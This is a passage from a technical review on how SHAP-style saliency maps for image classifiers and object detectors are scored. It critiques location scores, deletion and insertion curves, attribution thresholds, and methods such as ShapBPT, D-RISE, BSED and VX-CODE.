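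The opposite problem affects maps that give every pixel some attribution. *G-CAME* (2023) reports that, on an object detector, the highest point of the D-RISE map fell in the object's box in 86% of cases, but only 18.4% of the map's attribution was inside it. *G-CAME* treats the low share as noise. A constant background level would have the same effect. If the box covers 10% of the image and every pixel inside has twice the attribution of every pixel outside, the share is 18%, although the map picks out the object perfectly. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* reports similar figures for D-RISE on COCO, 0.95 on the pointing game and 0.19 for the share. Another method, ODAM, scored only 0.54 on the pointing game but had a slightly higher share, 0.20. An exact SHAP map has no such constant level, since a region that never changes the score gets zero.

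### Boxes and outlines

A box contains some background unless the object is an upright rectangle. A ball fills 79% of the smallest box around it. A ski 5 pixels wide lying diagonally across a 100-by-100-pixel box fills about 7%, so a map that lies entirely on the snow inside the box could get a share of 100%. The box around a car includes the road between the wheels and the shadow underneath, where a model that relies on asphalt would find it.

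An outline, or segmentation mask, marks only the object's pixels and removes most of this background. *Score-CAM*, which used boxes, noted that outlines would be more accurate. Outlines also make the target smaller, so a share measured against an outline can be compared with one measured against a box only if we know how much of the image each covers.

Scoring a map against an object's outline can still be inaccurate. A region that straddles the edge of a car spreads its attribution over both sides, and the outline usually includes the road seen through the car's windows. If a model recognises a shape partly by the empty space around it, some of the attribution for that shape correctly falls outside the outline. Arras and colleagues reduced this last effect in their synthetic images by placing objects close together and letting them overlap.

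Even with a perfect outline of the target, attribution outside it may be on the background or on another object. To separate these cases, Arras and colleagues drew two masks for their simple questions about a single object in a scene, one around that object and one around all the objects. Their background is a plain surface with no information about the answer, so attribution outside the second mask suggests a fault in the map. In an everyday photograph, such attribution may equally show correctly that the model uses context. Zhang and colleagues found maps for "sink" that pointed at the tap and listed this as a failure, much as the pointing game does.

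### Deletion and insertion

Another family of scores uses no annotations. For deletion, researchers start with the whole photograph and replace its pixels with a fill, beginning with the highest attributions, and record the model's score after each step. For insertion, they start with the fill, such as a blurred copy, and restore pixels in the same order. If the map is faithful, the model's score should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion. Researchers usually summarize each curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

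The classifier from the two-region example gave 0.9 to the whole photograph, 0.6 to the car alone, 0.3 to the background alone and 0.1 to the fill. If the map ranks the car first, the score goes from 0.9 to 0.3 to 0.1 under deletion and from 0.1 to 0.6 to 0.9 under insertion. If the map ranks the background first, the score goes from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.1 under deletion and from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.9 under insertion. This is worse on both tests, because the score falls more slowly under deletion and rises more slowly under insertion. If the classifier relied mainly on the road, the map that ranks the background first would score better.

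So these curves measure the model's response, not the position of the attribution. Sarpong and Commey caution that the curves depend on the fill. They also reflect only the order of the pixels, so in this example a map that gives the car 51% gets the same result as one that gives it 99%. The two families of scores do not always agree.

### ShapBPT and the "same conditions" argument

Rashid and colleagues used both families of scores to evaluate ShapBPT, their version of SHAP with regions that follow visible outlines. They mainly compared it with the standard Partition Explainer, which cuts the image with straight lines. They tested image classifiers on ImageNet photographs with object outlines, the YOLO11s detector on 274 COCO photographs, and several other models. Averaged over all experiments, ShapBPT had the best results on both IoU scores and on deletion and insertion. On ResNet-50, only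 Grad-CAM reached a similar IoU, and the Partition Explainer was slightly better on insertion. In a separate study, 20 people ranked four maps by helpfulness for each of four photographs. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of the rankings and the Partition Explainer first in 6%. They said they liked ShapBPT's crisp, clear look, which is a matter of presentation rather than faithfulness.

The IoU scores measure how much the maps overlap with human outlines, but the models may not rely on the outlined objects. Rashid and colleagues accept this, but argue that it should not bias the comparison between methods, because they evaluate all of them under the same conditions.

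They also ran a control in which the correct map is known. They replaced the neural network with a formula that outputs the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. Every pixel of the object then has the same SHAP value and every other pixel has zero, so a location score measures whether the map is correct. ShapBPT did better than the Partition Explainer whenever both used the same number of model runs, and the Partition Explainer needed many more runs to get similar results.

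Rashid and colleagues call this control fully unbiased. It removes the mismatch between model and annotation, but it also favors their method, because the region the formula depends on has exactly the kind of visible edge that ShapBPT detects. Measuring how much of the advantage remains without such an edge would require a formula that depends on, say, a square patch in the middle of the road. The formula also has no interaction between pixels, so the control can't reveal errors in how a method divides interactions.

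The argument about equal conditions is right in some cases. Suppose a classifier relies on the object in 80 photographs out of 100 and on the background in the other 20. A method that always marks exactly what the classifier relies on gets an average IoU of 0.80. A second method also marks what the classifier relies on, but less precisely. It gets 0.70 on the first 80 photographs and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.56. The 20 background photographs lower both methods' averages by a fifth, so the more precise method still scores higher.

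A third method that outlined the most prominent object regardless of the classifier would score 1.00 and beat both methods under the same conditions. The mismatch is harmless only if it lowers every method's score by about the same amount, and it does not lower the score of a method that favors objects regardless of the model. ShapBPT's attributions do come from the model's scores, but its regions fit human outlines better than straight cuts do, even where the areas the model relies on do not. The deletion and insertion results are better evidence for ShapBPT because they do not use the outlines.

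The argument doesn't help with judging a model. When methods are compared, an error they share can cancel out of the differences between their scores. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the car has one model and one score, and the mismatch between model and annotation is what they are trying to measure. On Swin, a newer type of classifier, Rashid and colleagues found that every method except ShapBPT put a lot of attribution on the background, which they took as a weakness of those methods. The overlap scores would look much the same if Swin did rely on the background and the other methods were right. ShapBPT also did best on deletion and insertion for this network, which supports their interpretation, but those tests change the image and don't compare the map with an outline.

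## What does it mean to require that 10% or 80% of the attribution fall on the object?

An attribution threshold is the minimum share of the attribution that must lie on the object for an image to pass, such as 10% or 80%. Judging a single model by its attribution share requires choosing a threshold. In the two-region example, the car had 69% of the attribution, so the same map passes at 10% and fails at 80%.

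Cinà and colleagues used thresholds of this kind to conclude that one network relies on spurious correlations and that another focuses on vehicles. They released the study as a preprint in July 2023 and revised it twice in February 2024. Its public record lists no journal or conference version. Two of its authors also worked on a follow-up, *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026), which still cites it as a preprint.

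### From a phrase to a hypothesis

The claim that "the model looks at the object" is too vague to test, so Cinà and colleagues replace it with a statement of the form "if A, then B". Condition A selects the images the hypothesis covers, and condition B is the requirement their maps must meet. In their example, a model classifies photographs of roads as safe or dangerous. A could be that the photograph has a box around a pedestrian and another around a zebra crossing, and B could be that the box around the crossing contains at least 80% of the attribution. The 80% is only an illustration, and they give no argument for it.

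They call agreement between the hypothesis and the maps "semantic match", a term from an earlier paper on medical AI, Cina, Rober and colleagues (2023), *Semantic match*. The purpose is to prevent confirmation bias. But a written condition doesn't establish why the pixels are highlighted. In slides for a talk, Cinà (2026), *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, asks how anyone would know from a highlighted head that a classifier has a concept of "head" and uses it to recognise a meerkat, and a threshold on the head's share of the attribution doesn't answer that.

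### Validity, median distance and AUC

The simplest way to test such a hypothesis is to count. Validity is the fraction of the images satisfying A whose maps also satisfy B. For a threshold $t$ on the attribution share,

$$\text{validity} = P(\text{share} \ge t \mid A)$$

The validity measure comes from *ExSum* (2022), which applied it to SHAP values for single words in a classifier of film reviews. Validity depends heavily on how demanding B is. The rule that strongly positive words have SHAP values of at least 0.479 was right 3.1% of the time, and the rule that they have values of at least −0.01 was right 90.4% of the time. *ExSum* therefore pairs validity with sharpness, the probability that a random word's SHAP value would not satisfy the rule. The strict rule had a sharpness of 99.8% and the loose one 28.6%. Cinà and colleagues define sharpness differently in a footnote and do not use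 it.

They also object that validity treats a share just above the threshold like one far above it, so they add two measures. Both start from a reference image that satisfies the hypothesis and define the distance between two images as the difference between their attribution shares. If the object has 40% of the attribution in one image and 10% in the other, the distance is 0.30.

The median distance is the median of all images' distances from the reference, so a small value means that most maps have a share close to the reference. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is a standard measure of how well a ranking separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a random image that satisfies the hypothesis is closer to the reference than a random image that does not. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance. Because both measures depend on the reference, Cinà and colleagues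 repeat the calculation with different references.

Suppose four images have attribution shares of 0.05, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.60, and the hypothesis is that the share is at least 0.10. Three of the four pass, so validity is 75%. Each of the three can serve as the reference:

| Reference | Distances of the four images | Median distance | AUC |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.12 | 0.07, 0, 0.03, 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
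| 0.15 | 0.10, 0.03, 0, 0.45 | 0.065 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.55, 0.48, 0.45, 0 | 0.465 | 1.00 |

With 0.12 as the reference, the AUC is 2/3 because two of the three passing images are closer to the reference than the failing image is, while the third, at 0.60, is further away. With 0.60 as the reference, all three passing images are closer than the failing one. This always happens when the reference has the highest share.

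The opposite hypothesis, that the share is below 0.10, holds for only one of the four images, so its validity is 25%. Yet with that image as the reference, its AUC is a perfect 1.00, and the median distance is 0.085. For any hypothesis that the share is below a threshold, only images with shares between the threshold and twice the threshold can lower the AUC, because two passing shares always differ by less than the threshold, and a share above twice the threshold differs from any passing share by more than that.

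The AUC is less informative than it looks, because its labels ("share of at least 0.10") come from the same numbers as the ranking. All three measures depend only on the list of shares, so, like any location score, they can't detect a map that misrepresents the model. The model's predictions affect these measures only if condition A depends on them, for example by restricting the test to correct predictions.

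The choice of distance also matters. In a small experiment on tabular data, Cinà and colleagues trained a model on three features and compared its SHAP values for different cases. The median distance was 0.20 over all three values and 0.09 after they dropped a feature that the hypothesis did not mention. They took the lower figure as a sign of a reasonable match. But dropping a coordinate can never increase a Euclidean distance, so the median could not have risen, whatever the model had learned.

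### The coloured shapes

The shapes come from MALeViC, a collection of synthetic scenes that Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, built to study words such as "big", whose meaning depends on context. Each scene shows several coloured shapes at random positions on a black background. A shape counts as big if its area exceeds

$$T = \text{Max} - k\,(\text{Max} - \text{Min})$$

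where Max and Min are the areas of the largest and smallest shapes in the scene, and $k$ varies randomly around 0.29 from scene to scene. If the areas range from 30 to 120 and $k$ is 0.29, the limit is 93.9 and a shape of 90 is small. If the largest shape has an area of only 100, the limit is 79.7 and the same shape is big.

Cinà and colleagues selected scenes with only squares and rectangles, exactly one of them red. They trained their network on 4,800 images, including flipped copies, and tested it on 200. It reached 91.5% accuracy, close to the 94% that Pezzelle and Fernández's best model reached on a related task that also required reading a sentence naming the shape. Because $k$ is random, no model can get every borderline case right.

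For each image, Cinà and colleagues added up the absolute SHAP values of the pixels inside the red shape's box and divided by the total for the image. (Their formula omits the absolute values, but their text specifies them.) They then tested four hypotheses:

- the red shape has at least 10% of the attribution
- it has at least 10% and the prediction is correct
- it has less than 5% and the prediction is correct
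- it has less than 5% and the prediction is wrong

All four hypotheses got a high AUC, and the median distances were typically about 0.06. Cinà and colleagues conclude that all four have a good semantic match. But two of the hypotheses contradict each other, since no image can have both at least 10% and less than 5% of its attribution on the red shape. A measure on which both score well can't be used to choose between them. Cinà and colleagues do not report validity, which would show how many images satisfy each hypothesis.

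The median distance allows a rough estimate of the shares. If the reference has a share below 0.05 and half of the images lie within 0.06 of it, at least half have shares below 0.11. So the red shape usually gets only a small part of the attribution, as Cinà and colleagues say.

Cinà and colleagues next considered the red, largest and smallest shapes together, since these three determine the label, and used thresholds of 30% and 15%. The AUCs were again high, though at the 30% threshold they varied a lot with the reference, and the median distances were roughly 0.10 to 0.20. They claim to "prove" that the network relies on spurious correlations because the three shapes together usually receive less than half of the attribution, and they assume that no other shape should affect the answer. In the first version of the preprint, they cited the same figures but wrote only that the result "strongly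 suggests" this.

The earlier wording was also too strong, because SHAP would give some attribution to other shapes even if the classifier were perfect. For example, suppose a scene has shapes with areas of 30, 80, 110 and 120, the shape of area 80 is red, and the classifier applies the rule exactly with $k = 0.29$. To keep the calculation short, we assume SHAP hides only the two largest shapes. When both are hidden, the limit is 65.5 and the red shape is big. When at least one is visible, the limit is at least 86.8 and the red shape is small. The score for "small" is therefore 0 when both are hidden and 1 otherwise, so each of the two shapes gets a SHAP value of 1/2. The shape of area 110 is neither red nor the largest or smallest in the scene, but it gets as much attribution as the largest because it becomes the largest when SHAP hides the shape of area 120.

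Attribution on the black background could also be legitimate, depending on the fill, which Cinà and colleagues do not name. With a black fill, black pixels get a SHAP value of exactly zero, so any attribution that isn't on the three shapes must be on the other shapes. If the fill comes from other scenes, a black patch can get attribution because those scenes have a shape there and this one does not. That attribution could be legitimate because the absence of a large shape is relevant when a classifier compares sizes.

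Cinà and colleagues also don't say which correlation the network supposedly uses. The images have no scenery, and the positions of the shapes are random. The network could use the red shape's own area as a shortcut, since larger shapes are more likely to exceed the limit, but its attribution would then fall on the red shape. It may use some other shortcut, such as the total area of all the shapes. Changing the size of a middle shape and recording the network's output would have tested this directly, and would have been easy with synthetic scenes.

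### The vehicles

The revised preprint adds an experiment on real photographs from VOC2006, a collection in which boxes mark the vehicles, people and animals. Cinà and colleagues trained a network of the same design on 1,277 photographs and their mirror images to decide whether a photograph contains a vehicle. They tested the same kinds of hypotheses as before, but with a range of thresholds.

The median distance was about 0.45 for the hypothesis that at least 90% of the attribution lies in the boxes. It was also about 0.45 for the hypothesis that less than 10% lies in the boxes and the prediction is correct. Cinà and colleagues infer from this that the boxes usually hold a substantial part of the attribution and that context "plays no role".

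The median distances let us estimate the typical share of attribution inside the boxes. A reference that satisfies the 90% hypothesis has a share between 0.90 and 1, so if half of the photographs lie within 0.45 of it, the median share is between 0.45 and 0.55. The 10% hypothesis gives the same range from the other end. In a typical photograph, then, about half of the attribution is outside the boxes. If the maps are right, this is evidence against the claim that context plays no role.

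Whether half of the attribution is a lot depends on how much of the image the object covers, which Cinà and colleagues don't report for either experiment. The two experiments got opposite verdicts, but the network with the less favourable verdict could easily have the more concentrated maps. Suppose the three shapes cover 6% of a scene and get 30% of the attribution, while the boxes cover half of a photograph and get half of the attribution. The attribution is then five times as dense on the shapes as in the whole scene, but no denser in the boxes than in the whole photograph. These areas are invented, but nothing in the study rules them out.

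Summing absolute values adds to the uncertainty, because noise then moves each object's share of the attribution towards its share of the image area. This would lower the attribution share of small shapes and matter much less for boxes that fill half of the photograph.

In photographs without a vehicle, the target is a person or an animal, so attribution on a cow counts as attribution on the object. But the network only has to decide whether there is a vehicle, and it can do this correctly without using the cow. It is unclear where the attribution should fall when there is no vehicle.

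Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that both verdicts also assume the maps are faithful to some degree, but they did not alter any images to check this in either image experiment.

### A threshold relative to area

One can justify a threshold by comparing the share with what a uniform map would get. The same 10% can be high or low:

| | Box covers 3% of the image | Box covers 40% of the image |
|--|--|--|
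| Attribution share | 10% | 10% |
| Share divided by area share | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| Density outside the box divided by density inside | 0.28 | 6 |

Both boxes meet a fixed threshold of 10%, but the attribution in the small box is more than three times as dense as in the image as a whole. In the large box it is only a quarter as dense as in the whole image, so the attribution is concentrated outside the object.

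A threshold such as "twice the area share" corrects for this, but no map can pass it if the box covers more than half of the image. One can leave out photographs with large boxes, as Schulz and colleagues did, or use the ratio in the last row, which has no such limit. For an attribution share $s$ and an area share $a$, it is

$$\mu = \frac{(1-s)/(1-a)}{s/a}$$

A value of 1 means the attribution is equally dense inside and outside the box, and a higher value means it is denser outside.

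*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) introduced this ratio to measure how much two classifiers use context. It compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of the image, on photographs from VOC 2007. It made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the model. The two classifiers had fairly similar average precision for boats (0.77 for the deep network and 0.71 for the Fisher vector classifier), but the Fisher vector classifier had a high ratio because most of its attribution was on the water below the boat. The deep network's attribution was mostly on the boat itself. The Fisher vector classifier used much less context for cars and bicycles than for boats, perhaps because a street does not help to tell them apart. A single threshold for all classes would hide these differences, so it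 is better to report the ratio for each class separately.

Prins and colleagues ran into the same problems with language models. They compared pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and measured how much less probable the model rated each word in the wrong version. Their first measure is the fraction of the total change that comes from the words that matter. They point out that it ignores the direction of the change and depends on sentence length. These problems correspond to summing absolute values and ignoring area in saliency maps. Their second measure keeps the direction and subtracts the median contribution of all the words, so a score of 0 means the important words contribute no more than a typical word. They also gave up feature attribution, which they call unstable, and worked directly from the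 model's output on the two versions.

Finding that an object gets more attribution than its share of the image area is still weak evidence, because a region can attract attribution just by being conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that watermarks got far more attribution than their area would predict, even when no image in the network's training set had a watermark. This held for all five methods they tested, including Gradient SHAP, a variant of SHAP. An object with sharp edges may attract more attribution than a smooth road for the same reason.

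### A threshold from a control model

To allow for this, one can compute the same maps for a control model that makes little or no use of the object. A share counts as high only if the control model's maps rarely reach it, so the threshold could be, for instance, the share that only 5% of those maps exceed. Both models are tested with the same photographs, boxes, attribution method and fill, so area and conspicuous edges affect both sets of shares.

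Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a suitable pair of models. They pasted objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, with every object appearing in every scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to chance and the object network's did not. These tests show, without using any saliency map, which network needs the objects.

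Yang and Kim used the pair to compare attribution methods, not to set a threshold for a model. They did not test SHAP. For each method, they measured the average attribution on the objects in the object network and subtracted the average in the scene network. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that tends to trace edges, gave objects similar attributions in both networks. With a method like that, no threshold could separate a model that uses the object from one that does not.

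The scene network is an imperfect control because the objects did affect its score. It usually became more confident when the object was gone. With absolute SHAP values, this interference would count as attribution on the object and make the threshold too strict. Yang and Kim therefore claim to know only which network relies more on the objects, not by how much. Using a control also takes more work than computing a single saliency map, because the control model has to be trained on the same kind of images.

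Cinà and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their text experiment but not in their image experiments. They trained two language models to answer questions about short passages. One was trained on passages with the answer always in the first sentence, and the other on passages with answers in varying positions. The first model did badly on ordinary passages, which confirmed its bias independently of SHAP. The first sentence consistently received more than half of the attribution in the biased model, but most often 10% to 20% in the other. A threshold between 20% and 50% therefore has some justification for these models and this data. The 10% and 5% thresholds for the red shape have no such justification, and Cinà and colleagues cite no standard or earlier result for them.

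### Choosing the threshold on separate images, or reporting the whole curve

Someone who picks a threshold after seeing how much of the attribution falls on the object can get almost any result. *ExSum* avoids this by tuning its rules on one set of sentences and testing them on another. Nine rules for SHAP values, tuned to be right about 90% of the time, were right 90.7% of the time on the first set and 89.4% on the second. But random SHAP values would have satisfied them about 75% of the time, so the rules were not very informative. A threshold for saliency maps likewise needs to be checked on new photographs and against a uniform map, since it can be stable across photographs and yet so low that a uniform map would pass.

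Another option is to plot the fraction of images that pass at every threshold from 0 to 1, which avoids choosing a single threshold. In the four-image example, all four images pass up to a threshold of 0.05, three up to 0.12, two up to 0.15 and one up to 0.60. The area under this curve is the average share, 0.23. A second curve for the area shares of the same boxes shows how a uniform map would do, and a third can show the control model.

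The curve matters most when models differ in how consistent they are. Suppose one classifier places 40% of its attribution on the object in every photograph, while another places 10% there in half of the photographs and 90% in the rest. At a threshold of 30%, the first passes on every photograph and the second passes on half. At 80%, the first passes on none and the second still passes on half.

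## How is SHAP applied to object detectors, and where does the attribution fall?

SHAP divides a single number among the regions of a photograph, but a detector does not output one. A classifier always outputs a score for "car", whichever regions are masked, whereas a detector returns a list of boxes that changes from one masked copy to the next. If black patches cover the bonnet of a car, its box may shrink, move, change its label or vanish, so no entry in the list always corresponds to that car. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore had to decide how to measure a change in the output and which of the new boxes to use.

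### Turning a list of boxes into a score

Their method, D-RISE, scores each masked copy in four steps:

1. Choose a target detection, meaning a box with a label, and keep it fixed.
2. Run the detector on the masked copy.
3. Compare every new box with the target, and multiply the overlap of the two boxes by the agreement of their classes.
4. Take the highest of these products as the score of the copy.

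The overlap is the IoU of the two boxes. For the class agreement, D-RISE compares the two full lists of class probabilities by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other. If the detector outputs an objectness score, D-RISE multiplies by that too. Kuroki and Yamasaki use a simpler version, in which the class agreement is just the new box's probability for the target's class:

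$$v(S) = \max_{j}\; \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot p_j(c_t)$$

Here $S$ is the set of visible regions, $L_t$ and $c_t$ are the box and class of the target, $L_j$ is the $j$-th box that the detector finds in the masked copy, and $p_j(c_t)$ is that box's probability for the target's class. Suppose the target is a car and the detector finds three boxes in a masked copy:

| New box | Overlap with target | Probability of "car" | Product |
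|--|--|--|--|
| Slightly shifted | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Neighbouring car | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Right place, labelled "truck" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The copy scores 0.40. The factors are multiplied, so a box scores well only if its position and label are both right.

Cosine similarity and Kuroki and Yamasaki's score can give different maps. If hiding a region halves the probabilities of both "car" and "truck", the cosine similarity does not change because their proportions stay the same, but Kuroki and Yamasaki's score falls by half. An objectness score can reflect this loss of confidence, but only in detectors that output one.

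Once each copy has a score, the Shapley calculation is the same as for a classifier. But taking the highest product also affects location scores. Suppose the detector finds each of two adjacent cars with a probability of 0.9 whenever that car is visible, regardless of what surrounds it. One car is the target, and the other car's box overlaps the target's by 0.2. When only the second car is visible, the score is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The second car therefore adds 0.18 if it is revealed before the target and nothing if it is revealed after, so its SHAP value is 0.09. The target car gets 0.81. A tenth of the attribution falls on a neighbour that has no effect on the target's detection. In crowded scenes, some attribution outside the box may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than the detector.

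### Explaining a missed object

The target can also be the ground-truth box of an object that the detector missed, in which case the map shows which regions raise or lower the score of the nearest match. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for one missed backpack, and the map still highlighted the straps. They infer that the detector had picked up useful features and probably lost the backpack at a later stage, for example when it discarded overlapping boxes. A map with no clear highlights would suggest that the detector had never learned the features. They also compared maps for the correct and the predicted detection. In one photograph, the detector labelled a television "microwave", and the difference between the maps pointed to the surroundings.

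SHAP values are useful here because they can be negative. Kuroki and Yamasaki computed a SHAP map for the ground-truth box of a person that YOLOv5s had missed in a photograph. The negative values lay mostly on the background. When they blacked out a few of the most negative pixels, the detector found the person. The same procedure changed a dog's label from "horse" to "dog" and corrected a box that had included both a cat and reflections on a nearby car. These interventions confirm that the detector's output depended on those pixels, but each was done on a single photograph, and a black patch also adds a new edge to the image.

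An attribution share is much less reliable for a missed object than for a detected one. If the best match scores only 0.05, the SHAP values may be, say, +0.30 and −0.25, so the share depends heavily on how one treats the negative values.

### BSED

Kuroki and Yamasaki's method, BSED, divides the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and hides patches by filling them with black. An image about 600 pixels on a side has a few hundred patches, so BSED has to approximate the Shapley values.

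The approximation treats a random order of patches as random arrival times between 0 and 1. When a patch arrives at time $p$, each other patch is already visible with probability $p$. The patch's SHAP value is therefore its average gain under these conditions, averaged over all $p$ from 0 to 1. BSED approximates this average using only four values of $p$ (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%). For each value, it draws 6,000 random masks and, in effect, subtracts the mean score of the image copies with the patch hidden from the mean score of those with it visible.

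In the earlier example, the model gives a score of 1 only if all three regions are visible. Adding a region raises the score by $p^2$ on average, because both of the others must already be visible. The exact SHAP value is 1/3. Using only $p = 50\%$ would give 0.25, and averaging over BSED's four values of $p$ gives 0.30.

The three values of 0.30 add up to 0.90 instead of 1, and the attributions for real detections also fail to add up to the score. For YOLOv5s on COCO, their sum differed from the detection's score by 0.51 on average with one value of $p$, and by 0.18 with four. Kuroki and Yamasaki use these results to show that BSED satisfies the efficiency property better than other methods do, but because the score can't be higher than 1, an average error of 0.18 is still at least 18% of the amount to be divided.

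D-RISE also uses random masks, but only with half of the patches visible, and it simply adds up the masks with their scores as weights. Kuroki and Yamasaki gave both methods the same score and the same way of generating masks. They tested them on a random 10% of the validation images of COCO and VOC for YOLOv5s, and ran two more detectors on COCO. Each cell gives D-RISE first and BSED second:

| Detector and data | Attribution share | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
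|--|--|--|--|
| YOLOv5s, COCO | 0.205 / 0.244 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.636 / 0.667 |
| YOLOv5s, VOC | 0.311 / 0.338 | 0.043 / 0.041 | 0.551 / 0.581 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 0.219 / 0.269 | 0.053 / 0.052 | 0.737 / 0.770 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.275 / 0.327 | 0.213 / 0.201 | 0.826 / 0.853 |

BSED is consistently better by a modest margin, though the difference in deletion on COCO is too small to distinguish from chance for either YOLO model. On VOC, Grad-CAM had a share of 0.336, almost the same as BSED's, but did far worse on insertion, with 0.439. On one graphics processor, BSED took 174 seconds to produce a single map and D-RISE took 47 seconds, which is roughly the ratio expected because BSED uses four sets of masks instead of one.

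### Why most of the attribution lies outside the box

With a share of 0.244, about three quarters of the attribution lies outside the box. One explanation is that YOLOv5s detects objects mainly by their surroundings, but there are at least four others.

Many boxes in COCO are small. If the boxes covered 8% of the image on average, a share of 0.244 would be three times what a uniform map gets, and if they covered 25%, it would be no better than chance. Kuroki and Yamasaki do not report the area share with their results. (The boxes also appear to be the detector's own predictions, since these were the targets, so the share measures agreement with the predicted position and not with an annotation.)

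The way they compute the share matters even more. They first rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, because some of the methods produce negative attributions. Suppose the box covers 10% of the image, every pixel in it has an attribution of +10, and every pixel outside has 0 except for one small patch at −2. The box holds all the positive attribution, but rescaling in effect adds 2 to every pixel, so the pixels in the box count 12 each and almost all the others count 2. That one patch lowers the box's share from 100% to 40%.

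Their results are consistent with this effect. With a single value of $p$, BSED's map is essentially D-RISE's map multiplied by a constant, with another constant added to every pixel, and rescaling removes both. The shares on COCO were almost the same, 0.211 and 0.205. Summing the positive SHAP values inside and outside the box before any rescaling would avoid the problem.

Sampling noise also spreads attribution over the background. Kuroki and Yamasaki looked at patches whose removal changed the detection's score by less than 0.005. Pixels in these patches had an average absolute attribution of 0.0000014. In an image of 600 by 600 pixels, that is about half the most an average pixel can get, since a score of at most 1 divided among 360,000 pixels is about 0.0000028 each. Kuroki and Yamasaki nevertheless count it as practically zero. Some of this attribution may be correct, because a patch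 can make no difference to the complete photograph and still matter when other patches are hidden.

The last explanation is the scoring rule, which can put attribution on neighbouring objects of the same class. YOLOv5s may still use context, as the examples from D-RISE suggest detectors often do, but the share of 0.244 does not measure how much it does so.

### VX-CODE and regions that work together

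Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, argue that existing maps miss features that matter only in combination. Their method, VX-CODE, uses a score like D-RISE's but searches for one good order of patches instead of averaging over random orders. The insertion form starts from an empty image and at each step adds the patch that raises the score most. The deletion form starts from the photograph and at each step removes the patch whose loss lowers the score most.

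VX-CODE can also add or remove patches in groups, which lets it account for interactions between them. Suppose a detector responds to a car only if both headlights are visible. Adding either headlight alone to an empty image changes nothing, so testing patches one at a time can't distinguish a headlight from a piece of road, but testing pairs immediately identifies the headlights. An 8 by 8 grid has 2,016 pairs, so to limit computation, VX-CODE tests groups only among the 30 most promising patches and only for the first tenth of the search.

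The resulting numbers are not SHAP values, and Yamauchi and colleagues state that they do not aim to approximate them. In the insertion form, the first patch always gets 1, and each later patch gets 1 minus the score reached before it was added. If adding three patches one at a time raises the score from 0 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.9, the patches get 1, 0.5 and 0.2, although they raised the score by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

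Yamauchi and colleagues computed location scores for 1,000 detections by DETR, a detector built on the transformer architecture, on COCO:

| Method | Highest point in the box | Attribution share, box | Attribution share, outline |
|--|--|--|--|
| D-RISE | 0.889 | 0.130 | 0.079 |
| VX-CODE, insertion | 0.951 | 0.520 | 0.351 |
| VX-CODE, deletion | 0.965 | 0.644 | 0.443 |

The difference in attribution share is large, but part of it comes from VX-CODE's design. If the detected box covers no more than 20% of the image, VX-CODE only tests patches whose centres lie within a seventh of the image's width and height from the box. Patches further away get zero attribution without being tested. A centred box that is a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the image covers 4% of the image but 17% of the tested area, so even a uniform map over that area would score about four times the 4% expected by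 chance. The restriction saves time and is often harmless, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding out whether a detector relies on distant background, such as the sky above a small boat.

Yamauchi and colleagues note that location scores do not measure faithfulness, and they rely mainly on deletion and insertion. For the class score of Faster R-CNN, over 1,000 detections, VX-CODE got 0.922 on insertion and 0.025 on deletion, against 0.864 and 0.089 for D-RISE. On 100 detections by DETR, it also beat Shapley values estimated from 200 samples. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a method that adds whichever patch raises the score most directly optimises the insertion curve, while Shapley values average over all orders and are not designed to maximise the score for any single order. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomising DETR's weights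 was close to zero, which is better evidence that the maps reflect the model.

They also trained DETR on photographs with a square marker just outside the upper right corner of the bounding box. In about 30% of the photographs, the objects had no annotation and training treated them as background. The detector came to need both the marker and the object, and its mean average precision was 83.4 with markers and 34.7 without. D-RISE mostly highlighted the marker, while VX-CODE highlighted both. For dogs, VX-CODE was better on insertion (0.840 against 0.690) and D-RISE on deletion (0.014 against 0.040, where lower is better). These results make sense because removing the marker is enough to lose the detection, but recovering the detection takes both the marker and the object.

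The score can also separate a detector's two tasks, locating an object and classifying it. Yamauchi and colleagues weighted box overlap and class agreement differently. With almost all the weight on overlap, the map for a surfboard highlighted the areas near its two ends, which determine the extent of the box. Attribution near the edge of a box, or just beyond it, may therefore relate to the object's extent rather than its class.

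*Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) applies a similar greedy search to Grounding DINO and Florence-2, two detectors that process both images and text.

### DetDSHAP

All the methods so far treat the detector as a black box and run it many times. Hogan and Aouf (2025), in *DetDSHAP*, adapt DeepSHAP instead, which works backwards through the network from its output to the pixels. (Earlier, they had applied KernelSHAP to detectors on drones.)

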